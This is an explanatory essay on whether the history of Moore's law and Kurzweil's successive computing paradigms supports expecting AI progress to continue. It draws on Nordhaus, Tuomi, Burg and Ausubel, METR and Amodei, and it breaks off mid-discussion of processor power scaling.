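# Does Moore's law give reason to expect AI progress to continue through successive technological paradigms?

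## What are Moore's law, S-curves and technological paradigms?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a leading computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are tiny electrical switches that do a chip's calculations and hold its data. The silicon chip dates from around 1960, but the amount of computing a dollar could buy had already been growing fast for decades, on several different kinds of machine. Some people who work on artificial intelligence infer from this history that when one way of improving a technology runs out, another takes over, so AI should keep improving even if today's methods stall. Whether this inference holds depends partly on which quantity was growing, and people now use "Moore's law" to refer to several different ones.

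### What Moore observed

In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the first companies to make integrated circuits, which are single pieces of silicon that carry many electronic components. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained that putting more components on a piece of silicon spreads its price over more of them, so each one gets cheaper. But more components also mean more ways for a chip to fail, so a smaller share of chips work, and past some point the cost per component rises again. At the time, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore found that this number had been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

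So the original observation was about the most economical chip, not the one with the most components that anyone could build. Moore based it on only five data points, according to Chris Mack, a specialist in chip printing, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. The forecast was still right to within a factor of two. By 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded, was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components.

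Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, traced a roughly 65,000-fold rise in components per chip since 1959 to three sources. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these give a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components. He saw no reason for the first two trends to slow soon, but the newest memory design had almost no wasted space left to remove, so he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

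The revised forecast is the one people now call Moore's law, and it has held up well. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. The revision lowered the predicted growth considerably, from a factor of 1,024 per decade with annual doubling to a factor of 32 with doubling every two years. One source of improvement ran low and Moore foresaw nothing that would make up the difference, but growth stayed exponential at a slower pace.

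The doubling is a pattern in past data, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) stresses, and nothing in physics requires it. Mack argues that the doubling also became a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies came to expect it and worked to keep up.

### Transistors, speed and computing power per dollar

People often use "Moore's law" to describe growth in any of four quantities. Transistor count is the number of transistors on one chip. Transistor density is the number per unit of area, so a chip can gain transistors by getting either denser or bigger. Speed is how fast a chip calculates. Until the 2000s, speed rose almost automatically as transistors shrank. Computing power per dollar is the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys.

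The popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, comes from mixing two of these. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Moore as saying, "I never said 18 months". He explained that his Intel colleague Dave House expected performance to double sooner than the transistor count, because chips were gaining transistors and the transistors were also getting faster.

For most purposes, computing power per dollar matters more than the transistor count. The blog post *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023) notes that customers pay for speed and storage and have no use for transistors as such. The two measures can also grow at different rates, since a better chip may cost more. According to *Chip performance per dollar*, from the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's recent GB300 chip delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation,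 so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Moore's law in the strict sense covers only the chip era, so the century-long record that people cite in arguments about AI is one of computing power per dollar.

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in each equal period. Its pace is usually given as a doubling time. Something that starts at 1,000 and doubles every two years reaches 2,000 after two years, 32,000 after ten and just over a million after twenty. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have gained 49% a year in performance per dollar since 2023, which means a doubling every 1.7 years. Most charts of Moore's law use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each step up multiplies the value by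 a fixed factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

Exponential growth cannot continue forever in a finite world, and a common way for it to end is an S-curve, also known as a sigmoid or logistic curve. The share of households with a telephone is a simple case: it can climb quickly from a low level, but it cannot pass 100%. The standard formula is

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

Here f(t) is the size of the quantity at time t, and e is a constant, about 2.718. K is the ceiling that the curve approaches but never reaches. The rate r sets how steeply the curve climbs. τ (tau) is the time of the inflection point, when the quantity reaches half its ceiling and is growing fastest in absolute terms. After that, the yearly gains shrink.

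An S-curve looks exponential long before τ because the term e^(−r(t − τ)) is then so large that the 1 added to it in the denominator makes almost no difference. Without the 1, the formula becomes K·e^(r(t − τ)), which is exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 / r. The curve's proportional growth rate is r(1 − f/K), so it is still 99% of its initial value when the curve is at 1% of the ceiling, and half its initial value at the inflection point.

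The table compares an S-curve with the exponential it resembles at the start. The S-curve initially doubles every year and has a ceiling of 1,024.

| Years from the inflection point | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| −5 | 31 | 32 |
| −2 | 205 | 256 |
| 0 | 512 | 1,024 |
| +2 | 819 | 4,096 |
| +5 | 993 | 32,768 |

The two curves differ by 3% five years before the inflection point, which is less than the error in most measurements of technology, and by a factor of 33 five years after it.

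### What counts as a paradigm

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, uses "paradigm" to mean a method of solving a technical problem that people can improve for years before it reaches its limits. Vacuum tubes were one paradigm for building computers, and integrated circuits are a later one. He claims that each paradigm follows its own S-curve and that a successor takes over as the curve flattens, so the technology as a whole keeps improving exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

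Kurzweil uses "paradigm" to mean a method of getting more computing for the money. When a new paradigm replaces an old one, the method changes but the goal stays the same. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had used the word for a whole framework of scientific theory and practice, whose replacement changes which questions scientists ask and which answers they accept. The economist Giovanni Dosi, who adapted Kuhn's idea to technology in 1982, used it for an outlook that steers engineers towards certain problems and certain directions of improvement.

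Kurzweil's definition does not specify how big a change must be to count as a new paradigm. Moore's "cleverness" was a way of fitting more onto a chip. It worked for about fifteen years and then approached a limit, so it could count as a small paradigm. Kurzweil instead treats it, along with bigger chips and finer lines, as part of the single paradigm of the integrated circuit. Anyone who counts successive paradigms in another field, including AI, also has to decide how big a change must be to count.

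### How developers make a language model

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers build these models in stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The model receives a passage from an enormous collection of text, predicts the next word or part of a word, and compares its prediction with the actual text. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Over trillions of words, the model learns a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and programming skill, because all of these help with prediction. But learning to continue text doesn't by itself make the model useful.

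In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it works. Automatic checks are cheap and their results are hard to dispute, so this kind of training has helped most in mathematics and coding. It works less well when nobody can define a good result precisely, or when the result takes a long time to show. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, gives the example of picking a new line of research.

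Finally, developers can use more computing power while the finished model is answering. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before it replies. Taking more steps uses more computing power and often gives a better answer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dates the first reasoning models to September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini.

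### How researchers measure AI progress

Some common measures describe what goes into a model, such as training compute, the number of calculations used to train it. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced ones, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This growth reflects effort as much as technology, because a company can increase training compute just by buying more chips.

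A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's error to its compute, data or size. In pretraining, "error" means how badly the model predicts text. The formula is typically a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error (the part that training can remove) by about the same percentage. With an exponent of 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11%, and another tenfold increase cuts the remainder by about 11% again. Like Moore's law, these formulas summarise past measurements. They describe prediction error, and a small drop in it can come with either a large or a negligible change in what the model can do.

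Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves when researchers find better training methods, data or network designs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how fast it improves. Epoch AI estimated that the compute required halves about every eight months. A paper by Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold gain per year, which means a halving every seven and a half months. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the gain is fourfold per year, which means a halving every six months.

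Other measures are meant to capture ability directly. One is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has an AI model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to the results, with the model's chance of success falling as the human working time rises. The time horizon is the human working time at which that chance is 50%.

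A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. By May 2026 METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer ones.

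A single benchmark, or standard test, can't track AI progress for long, because it is uninformative when every model fails it or every model passes it. As models improve, their scores on any one benchmark follow an S-curve, which flattens near 100% because the test has a maximum score. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale with no maximum, using models that have taken several of the tests to estimate how hard each test is.

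The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Scores can be compared by their differences but not their ratios, so it is meaningless to say that a model's score has doubled. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, linear growth in the index would mean exponential growth in the time horizon.

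## How does the argument run from Moore's law to AI?

In January 2001 engineers were still shrinking transistors on schedule, but they would have to stop once the parts were only a few atoms wide. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that computing would keep improving anyway, because Moore's law described only the latest of five paradigms and a sixth would follow it. The argument about AI is modeled on this one.

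### Kurzweil's 49 machines

Kurzweil calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, with each of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He preferred this measure to transistor counts because it also reflects improvements in the design of the whole computer, such as processing several instructions at once. He sorted the machines into five paradigms.

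| Paradigm | What did the calculating | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical | Moving parts driven by electricity | Calculating machines for the 1890 US census |
| Relay | Switches moved by electromagnets | A British code-breaking machine of the Second World War |
| Vacuum tube | Glass tubes that control a current with no moving parts | The computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election |
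| Transistor | Separate transistors wired together | Machines for the first space launches |
| Integrated circuit | Many transistors on one piece of silicon | The personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

On a logarithmic chart, the machines followed a line that bent upwards instead of a straight one. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. He called this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and he fitted a formula to it:

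calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives one calculation every 28 hours for 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second for 2000. The implied doubling time falls from about four years to about 1.2 years over the century. Ilkka Tuomi, a critic of Kurzweil, disputes the data behind the curve.

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019. Chips were flat, so he thought the obvious next paradigm was three-dimensional circuits, like the brain's. He listed several technologies that might take computing further, including carbon nanotubes, three-dimensional silicon, optical computing and quantum computing. By his count, computing had already moved from an exhausted paradigm to a new one at least four times. He also thought the time a paradigm shift takes was halving every decade.

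### Why he expected successors

Kurzweil used two feedback loops to explain why another paradigm should appear when the current one reaches its limits, since a chart of past machines can't explain this. He believed that both loops operate in any evolutionary process, biological or technological.

In one loop, people use better tools to build even better ones. Engineers design new chips on computers, so faster computers help them design the next generation sooner. In the other, successful technologies attract more resources. As computing gets cheaper, people find more uses for it and spend more on it, which pays for further improvement.

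He put both loops into a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on computing. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, so V = aW. He also assumed that computers help to produce new knowledge, at a rate proportional to how much computing people have. If spending is constant, this gives

dW/dt = cV = acW

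so knowledge grows in proportion to itself. Both W and V then grow exponentially with a fixed doubling time, and better tools alone give what Kurzweil called a "regular Moore's Law".

To add the second loop, he let spending grow exponentially too. The equation becomes

dW/dt = cNV = acNW

The growth rate of V is now acN, which rises as N rises, so the doubling time keeps getting shorter. This is the double exponential he saw in his chart. (The solution he printed works out to an exponential of t², which accelerates more slowly, but his equations do lead to a double exponential.)

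The exponential growth depends heavily on the assumption that new knowledge arrives at a rate proportional to computing power. Suppose instead that the rate rose only with the square root of computing power, because the easy discoveries come first. With constant spending, computing power would then grow with the square of time. After ten times as long, it would be about a hundred times as great, and the doubling time would keep lengthening.

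The equations also have no term for paradigms or for a method running out, so smooth handovers are an assumption of the model. Kurzweil's reason for expecting smooth handovers comes instead from his answer to the objection that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they have eaten the food. He replied that technology draws on two resources with no comparable limit. One is the growing stock of tools and knowledge, since each stage supplies better tools for the next. The other is a steady supply of new options, which comes from human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepted that matter and energy limit how much computing is physically possible, but he didn't expect anyone to approach that limit this century.

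Kurzweil applied the law to all technology, and gave DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications and the internet as further examples. This breadth matters because a law that held only for computer hardware would give no direct reason to expect AI progress to continue.

### Two ways to get from computing to AI

People draw two different conclusions about AI from this history.

In the hardware version of the argument, computing power will keep growing and AI will follow it. This was mostly Kurzweil's own view. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He projected from his curve that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of every human brain on Earth around 2049. He called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient", because someone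 would still have to work out the software. He thought the most promising way to do that was to scan the brain in detail and copy its design, and he expected the law of accelerating returns to produce the scanners as well.

The hardware version of the argument later drew on scaling laws, which tie ability more closely to computing and don't require copying a brain. Dario Amodei of Anthropic relied on that link in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), an interview with the investor Anjney Midha. He expected large improvements even if nobody found a better algorithm, because companies were about to use so much more computing. The most expensive models of 2023 cost around $100 million to make, and he thought that some might cost as much as $10 billion in 2025, on chips that were also getting faster. Amodei thus attributes to higher spending much of the growth in computing that Kurzweil attributes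 to better chips.

In the capability version of the argument, AI ability is itself a trend that successive methods sustain. This version has the same structure as Kurzweil's argument, with AI ability in place of computing power per dollar, and methods such as pretraining in place of vacuum tubes and transistors. The blogger Scott Alexander published two essays in 2026 on questions this version raises.

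Either version can hold without the other. If chips stopped improving, the hardware version would be seriously weakened, but the capability version could still hold if training methods improved. If chips kept improving but extra computing no longer made models better, the capability version would require a new method, and cheaper chips would help only if that method could use them.

### Amodei's three dynamics

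Amodei, a natural source for the capability version, told Midha that near the end of his physics degree he studied Moore's law closely, read Kurzweil, and came away feeling that AI "was really going to go somewhere". But his later essays rest on AI's own record, and he doesn't present them as an application of Kurzweil's law.

Amodei gave his fullest account of how methods succeed one another in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that came close to the best American ones at a lower reported cost, and Amodei explained this with three "dynamics" of AI development.

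He began with scaling laws. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so steady gains require exponentially growing budgets unless something else changes.

Algorithms also keep becoming more efficient, which Amodei called "shifting the curve", and new chips have a similar effect. In his coding example, an idea that doubles efficiency lets a company reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that companies often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes of 2 times, and occasionally of 10 times. Ten improvements of 1.2 times multiply to a factor of about six. In 2020 his team estimated a total gain of 1.68 times a year, and in 2025 he guessed that the gain was fourfold. In the coding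 example, a fourfold gain would add about 12 percentage points a year with no increase in spending. He expected companies to spend more anyway, because a smarter model is worth so much to them that they put any savings into training one.

"Shifting the paradigm" is the part of Amodei's argument that resembles Kurzweil's. Amodei wrote that companies occasionally change what they are scaling up, or add a new kind of scaling. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining. In 2024 they also began to scale reinforcement learning, to make reasoning models. This greatly improved results on tasks with checkable answers. Raising spending on this stage from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three more tenfold increases.

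He called this moment a "crossover point", meaning that a powerful new paradigm was early on its scaling curve and could therefore improve quickly. He also used the phrase for a period in which several companies, including DeepSeek, could build good reasoning models, because any company with a strong pretrained model could afford the second stage. He expected this period to end as everyone spent more.

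Amodei's paradigm shift differs importantly from Kurzweil's in that the old method stayed in use. Computer makers stopped using vacuum tubes once they had transistors, but AI companies kept pretraining and added reinforcement learning on top, so a reasoning model starts with all the capabilities it gained from pretraining. Amodei did not say that pretraining had stopped producing gains, and a year later he was still reporting them.

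### What Amodei said in 2026

By January 2026, Amodei was describing the whole record of AI progress as one trend. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do, even as public opinion swings every few months between believing that AI has hit a wall and expecting a breakthrough that changes everything. He argued that if the exponential continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He called its continuation "not certain" but said that a decade of evidence supports it.

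His colleagues hedge similarly. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, quoted them as saying that "the exponential continues until it doesn't", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*. She said the company's staff had thought each year that the pace couldn't last, but it had. This argument extrapolates from a track record and gives no reason to expect a new method to appear when an old one fails.

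In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei what exactly AI companies were scaling now. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei answered that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017 and named "The Big Blob of Compute". It says that clever new techniques don't matter very much. What matters is a short list of things:

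- the amount of computing
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a training goal that can keep absorbing more computing
- keeping the calculations numerically stable, which filled the last two of his seven places

Predicting text and reinforcement learning are two such goals. He saw results in both improve by a similar amount each time training grew by a constant factor.

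This makes it harder to fit his view into Kurzweil's scheme. On the January 2025 account, reinforcement learning is a new paradigm, and AI has already moved from one paradigm to another at least once. But pretraining and reinforcement learning look more like two uses of the same method on the "Big Blob" account. AI's smooth progress since 2020 would then mostly show how long one paradigm can last, and would be little evidence of what happens when it ends.

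Amodei expected roughly the opposite of the slowdown that the title of Patel's interview could suggest. Models had gone from the level of a good high-school student to doing professional work, and he thought they were only a few years from what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center". He put the chance of getting there within ten years at 90%. His main doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

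Kurzweil's first feedback loop also appears in Amodei's writing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he reported that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so was already speeding up work on its successors. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) still appealed to scaling laws and more than a decade of evidence for them. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. This worried him enough to call for companies to slow down. Kurzweil's full model also predicts a rising growth rate, but Kurzweil derived the acceleration from growing resources, while Amodei attributes it to better tools.

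### The argument as four premises

Neither man sets out the whole inference from computing's history to AI's future in the texts above. Putting Kurzweil's law together with the capability version gives an argument with four premises:

1. Computing improved exponentially through several paradigms.
2. A general cause produced the successors, so their arrival was not just luck.
3. AI resembles computing in the respects that matter to that cause.
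4. When a current AI method stalls, a successor will arrive soon enough and resume from the level already reached.

If all four hold, AI should keep improving even if today's methods stop producing gains. The hardware version also needs the first two, but beyond those it needs a successor to today's chips and evidence that more computing will keep making AI more capable.

The first premise is historical, and testing it requires prices and speeds for machines from every paradigm, measured the same way. The years around each transition between paradigms matter most, because a stall would show up then. Kurzweil's 49 machines average about one every two years, so a five-year pause might contain only two or three of them. How he chose them also matters, because a list of famous machines may track the best performers and miss what most buyers could get for their money.

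The chart can't serve as the evidence for the second premise, because four handovers in a single technology could have come from either Kurzweil's feedback loops or luck. Physics may have happened to offer several ways to build a fast switch, and engineers may have happened to find each one in time. Detailed history could help tell these explanations apart, for instance by showing that the tools and profits of one paradigm were used to develop the next. Evidence from other technologies would help more, because Kurzweil's law covers all of them. A technology that stalled for decades despite better tools and growing investment would count against the law.

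The evidence needed for the third premise depends on how the second is resolved. If better tools and growing resources produced the successors in computing, the relevant evidence is whether AI speeds up AI research and whether better models attract more investment. If the real cause was that electronics had a great deal of physical room for improvement, the relevant evidence is how far today's AI is from any limit. Either way, the argument requires a measure of AI ability to take the place of computing power per dollar, and the trend may look exponential on one measure and not on another. In Amodei's coding example, the score rises by equal steps and can never pass 100%.

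The fourth premise concerns timing and starting level, and each needs its own evidence. On timing, it would help to know which alternatives researchers are working on now, how well these perform, and how long earlier methods took to get from a first demonstration to use in the best systems. A delay would leave forecasts based on the old trend much too high, even after growth resumed at the old pace. If ability doubles every year, pauses for five years and then resumes doubling every year, it stays at 1/32 of its level on the old trend.

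A new method's starting level depends on how much of the old method it can use. A reasoning model keeps what it learned in pretraining, so reinforcement learning began at the frontier. A method that needed an entirely different kind of network might have to learn everything from scratch. People could keep using the older models in the meantime, so AI wouldn't get worse, but the best available systems wouldn't improve until the new ones overtook them. If the new method began at an eighth of the old one's ability and doubled every six months, it would take a year and a half to catch up.

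## Did computing follow one steady curve through five paradigms?

The argument's first premise is right that computing has become vastly cheaper since the 1940s, as it moved from vacuum tubes to separate transistors to integrated circuits. But the pace has varied a great deal, and before the Second World War the price of a calculation fell very slowly. Kurzweil dates the start of rapid growth decades earlier, to electromechanical machines. The starting date matters because it determines how many changes of paradigm the exponential trend continued through.

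### Slow progress before the Second World War

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, compared with Kurzweil's 49, and measured their performance against pencil-and-paper arithmetic. The early machines could do little but add, so no single test suited every device. He therefore linked several measures into one index: addition time for the oldest devices, formulas combining speed and memory for mid-century computers, and modern benchmarks for recent ones. To check the combined index, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a personal computer. In this test the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, while the index had given 410 billion.

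Nordhaus found a sharp break in the trend, most likely in 1944, although the neighbouring years fit almost as well. His yearly rates imply these halving times for the cost of computing, after inflation:

| Period | Years for the cost to halve |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | More than 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 |

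The trend before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from no progress, though the cost of computing on the median device did fall about sixfold between the late 19th century and the 1940s. An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), put the gain over the century before World War II at perhaps tenfold. Kurzweil's formula, by contrast, implies a gain of about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940 alone.

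The early data are poor. Nordhaus considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates of an early machine's performance could differ by a factor of three. But even errors that large at both ends of the period would only raise a sixfold gain to about fiftyfold. He also recounts a 1946 contest in Tokyo in which a champion abacus user won four of five rounds against the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan.

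Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as computing. The machine that processed the 1890 US census, which Kurzweil uses as an example of his first paradigm, could count cards far faster than any other method but couldn't subtract, multiply or divide. It therefore looks like a much greater advance when judged on counting than on general arithmetic.

Kurzweil counted at least four transitions between paradigms, but only two in Nordhaus's series happened during rapid growth. The relay machines in the series date from 1939 to 1944, just before the break, and vacuum tubes arrived at the break. Transistors replaced tubes around 1960 with hardly any change in the pace of growth. The later move from separate transistors to microprocessors, which are whole processors on one chip, overlapped with the slowest period of growth since the war.

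Nordhaus could not explain that slowdown. The median computer of the 1980s had half the memory of the median computer of the 1970s, which suggests that many small machines had entered the sample. Some of the slowdown may therefore come from the changed mix of machines. His fits also cover ten years at a time, so they would hide a pause of two or three years. The series is therefore good evidence that computing improved across these two transitions, but weak evidence that it never stalled.

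Nordhaus supports Kurzweil on one point. Progress was faster from 1980 to 2006, when the series ends, than from 1945 to 1980, as Kurzweil's upward-bending curve requires.

### Was Moore's law ever valid?

Ilkka Tuomi (2002) went further in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, arguing that Moore's law would never end because it had never been true. He argued that chips had improved enormously, but not at a regular rate, and that people kept changing what the law meant.

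Tuomi used Intel's figures to plot the number of transistors on every processor the company had released up to the late 1990s. In the first decade the number doubled about every 22 months, though very irregularly. The doubling time was closer to 33 months after the 80386 processor of the mid-1980s, and about 54 months within the Pentium families of the 1990s. Processor speed also rose unevenly, and Intel's speed ratings, in millions of instructions per second, stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982.

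He also pointed out that some of the growth came from moving parts from separate chips onto the processor. In 1998 Intel sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors and, a couple of months later, a version with 19 million. The extra transistors were memory that had previously been separate.

Changes in the law's meaning helped to hide such irregularities. Moore's 1965 version described the chip with the lowest cost per component, and his 1975 version described the most complex chip made. His chart had a gap from 1965 to 1968 because no product of those years came close to the limit. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart in *Science* and *Scientific American* in 1977 with a label that no longer restricted it to the most complex chips, so readers could take it as the record of chips in general.

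Moore's revision was also wrong, though few people remember the error. He expected yearly doubling to continue until about 1980, largely because a new kind of memory chip was on its way. Those chips proved too sensitive to natural background radiation, and the slowdown came almost at once. Later the industry applied the law to standard memory chips and then to processors, sometimes counting transistors and sometimes measuring speed. Each version suited the industry at the time, and because they all shared a name, they came to look like a single law that had never failed.

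Tuomi's objections to the popular version hold up well, but his claim that the law was never valid goes too far. His own Intel figures, from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, work out to one doubling every 24.5 months, close to Moore's two-year rule. The rate varied within the period, and including every processor Intel sold, cheap or expensive, makes growth look less steady than counting only the best chips.

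Tuomi's evidence on prices also contains an arithmetical mistake. By the early 1990s, most economists who adjusted for quality found that computer prices had been falling by 20% to 30% a year. Tuomi took this to mean that prices halved every 45 or 32 months, but those are the doubling times for something growing by 20% or 30% a year. Prices falling at those rates halve in about 37 or 23 months. The correction matters most for the late 1990s. One study he cites found that desktop prices fell by 41% a year, which means they halved every 16 months rather than every 24, faster even than the popular 18-month rule. Another study of nearly the same years found a fall of only 17% a year, or a halving every 45 months.

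Kurzweil, who replied to Tuomi in 2003, had based his law on computing power per dollar, not transistor counts, so Tuomi's chip data do little to undermine it. The price data are a more serious challenge because they measure the quantity Kurzweil chose, and they show no constant rate of growth, though he never claimed one. His argument requires that growth not slow down when a paradigm runs out, and neither the prices nor the transistor counts that Tuomi collected rule that out.

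### How the choice of machines and measure shapes the chart

Anyone who draws such a chart has to choose a date for each machine. The 16-kilobit memory chip went on sale in 1976, but a date based on the number shipped would be nearer 1983, according to Tuomi. Moving a few points by several years can make an uneven trend look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

The measured rate of progress depends even more on whether one prices computing power alone or whole computers. Nordhaus found that the price of computing power halved about every 1.2 years between 1990 and 2002. The US government's quality-adjusted price index for computers and related equipment halved only about every 3.9 years between 1990 and 2004. Nordhaus attributes much of the gap to the parts of a computer other than the processor, including software. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price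 of one Dell computer, and disks, ports and software had not become cheaper nearly as fast.

Both figures are correct. A scientist who needs as many calculations as possible cares about the first, and an office buying computers cares about the second. But a chart of calculations per dollar follows the part of the computer that improved fastest, so it would tend to overstate how quickly technology in general improves.

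### Six waves of shrinking transistors

The curve is also uneven within a single paradigm. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, studied chips made by Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013. They measured transistors per square millimetre on each year's densest chip. This separated the shrinking of transistors from the growth in chip area, which doubled every 8.3 years.

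They first fitted two successive exponentials. Density doubled every 17 months from 1959 and every 33 months from 1973. Transistor counts doubled every 14 months and then every 25 months, close to Moore's two estimates. But every chip since 1999 was denser than the exponential fit predicted.

Two S-curves fitted better, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008. Six S-curves fitted better still:

| Wave | Midpoint | Technology that may have driven it |
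|---|---|---|
| A | 1966 | Flat silicon transistors, printed with light |
| B | 1972 | A transistor switched by an insulated metal contact |
| C | 1980 | Silicon in place of the metal contact |
| D | 1991 | None clearly identified |
| E | 1999 | The 80486 generation, with memory on the processor |
| F | 2008 | Printing with deep-ultraviolet lasers |

In a typical wave, density grew at least tenfold within about six years and then barely changed for at least three. Transistors shrank rapidly for only about two-thirds of the period.

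Burg and Ausubel compared the models using the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. The exponentials scored −26, the model with two S-curves −40 and the model with six −46. Converted to odds in the usual way, these scores mean that the data favour two S-curves over the exponentials by about 1,100 to 1, and six S-curves over two by about 20 to 1. These odds assume that the errors in different years are independent, which is doubtful because the same factories and designs carry over from one year to the next.

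The evidence for exactly six waves is weaker than it looks from the scores. Six S-curves have 18 adjustable parameters, and there is at most one chip a year to fit them to. The search procedure also looked for a steep rise followed by at least four nearly flat years, and it favoured plateaus. Because the modern data come only from Intel, some flat years may reflect the timing of its product launches. The official record ends in 2014, when Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes. Burg and Ausubel found that unofficial estimates for later chips agreed with their model.

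Still, this is Kurzweil's pattern on a smaller scale, all within his fifth paradigm. A tenfold gain every nine years is a doubling every 33 months, the same as the long-run rate of the simple exponential. The same chips can therefore follow a fairly steady trend over decades but a staircase from year to year. The flat years matter for anyone using computing's history to forecast AI, because even a successful run of new methods can include several years of almost no progress on a given measure.

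### Why processors stopped getting faster

For decades, smaller transistors had brought a second benefit. Suppose engineers make every dimension of a transistor smaller by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor. Then k² as many transistors fit into the same area, and each can switch k times as fast. The power that a transistor uses is proportional to

C × V² × f

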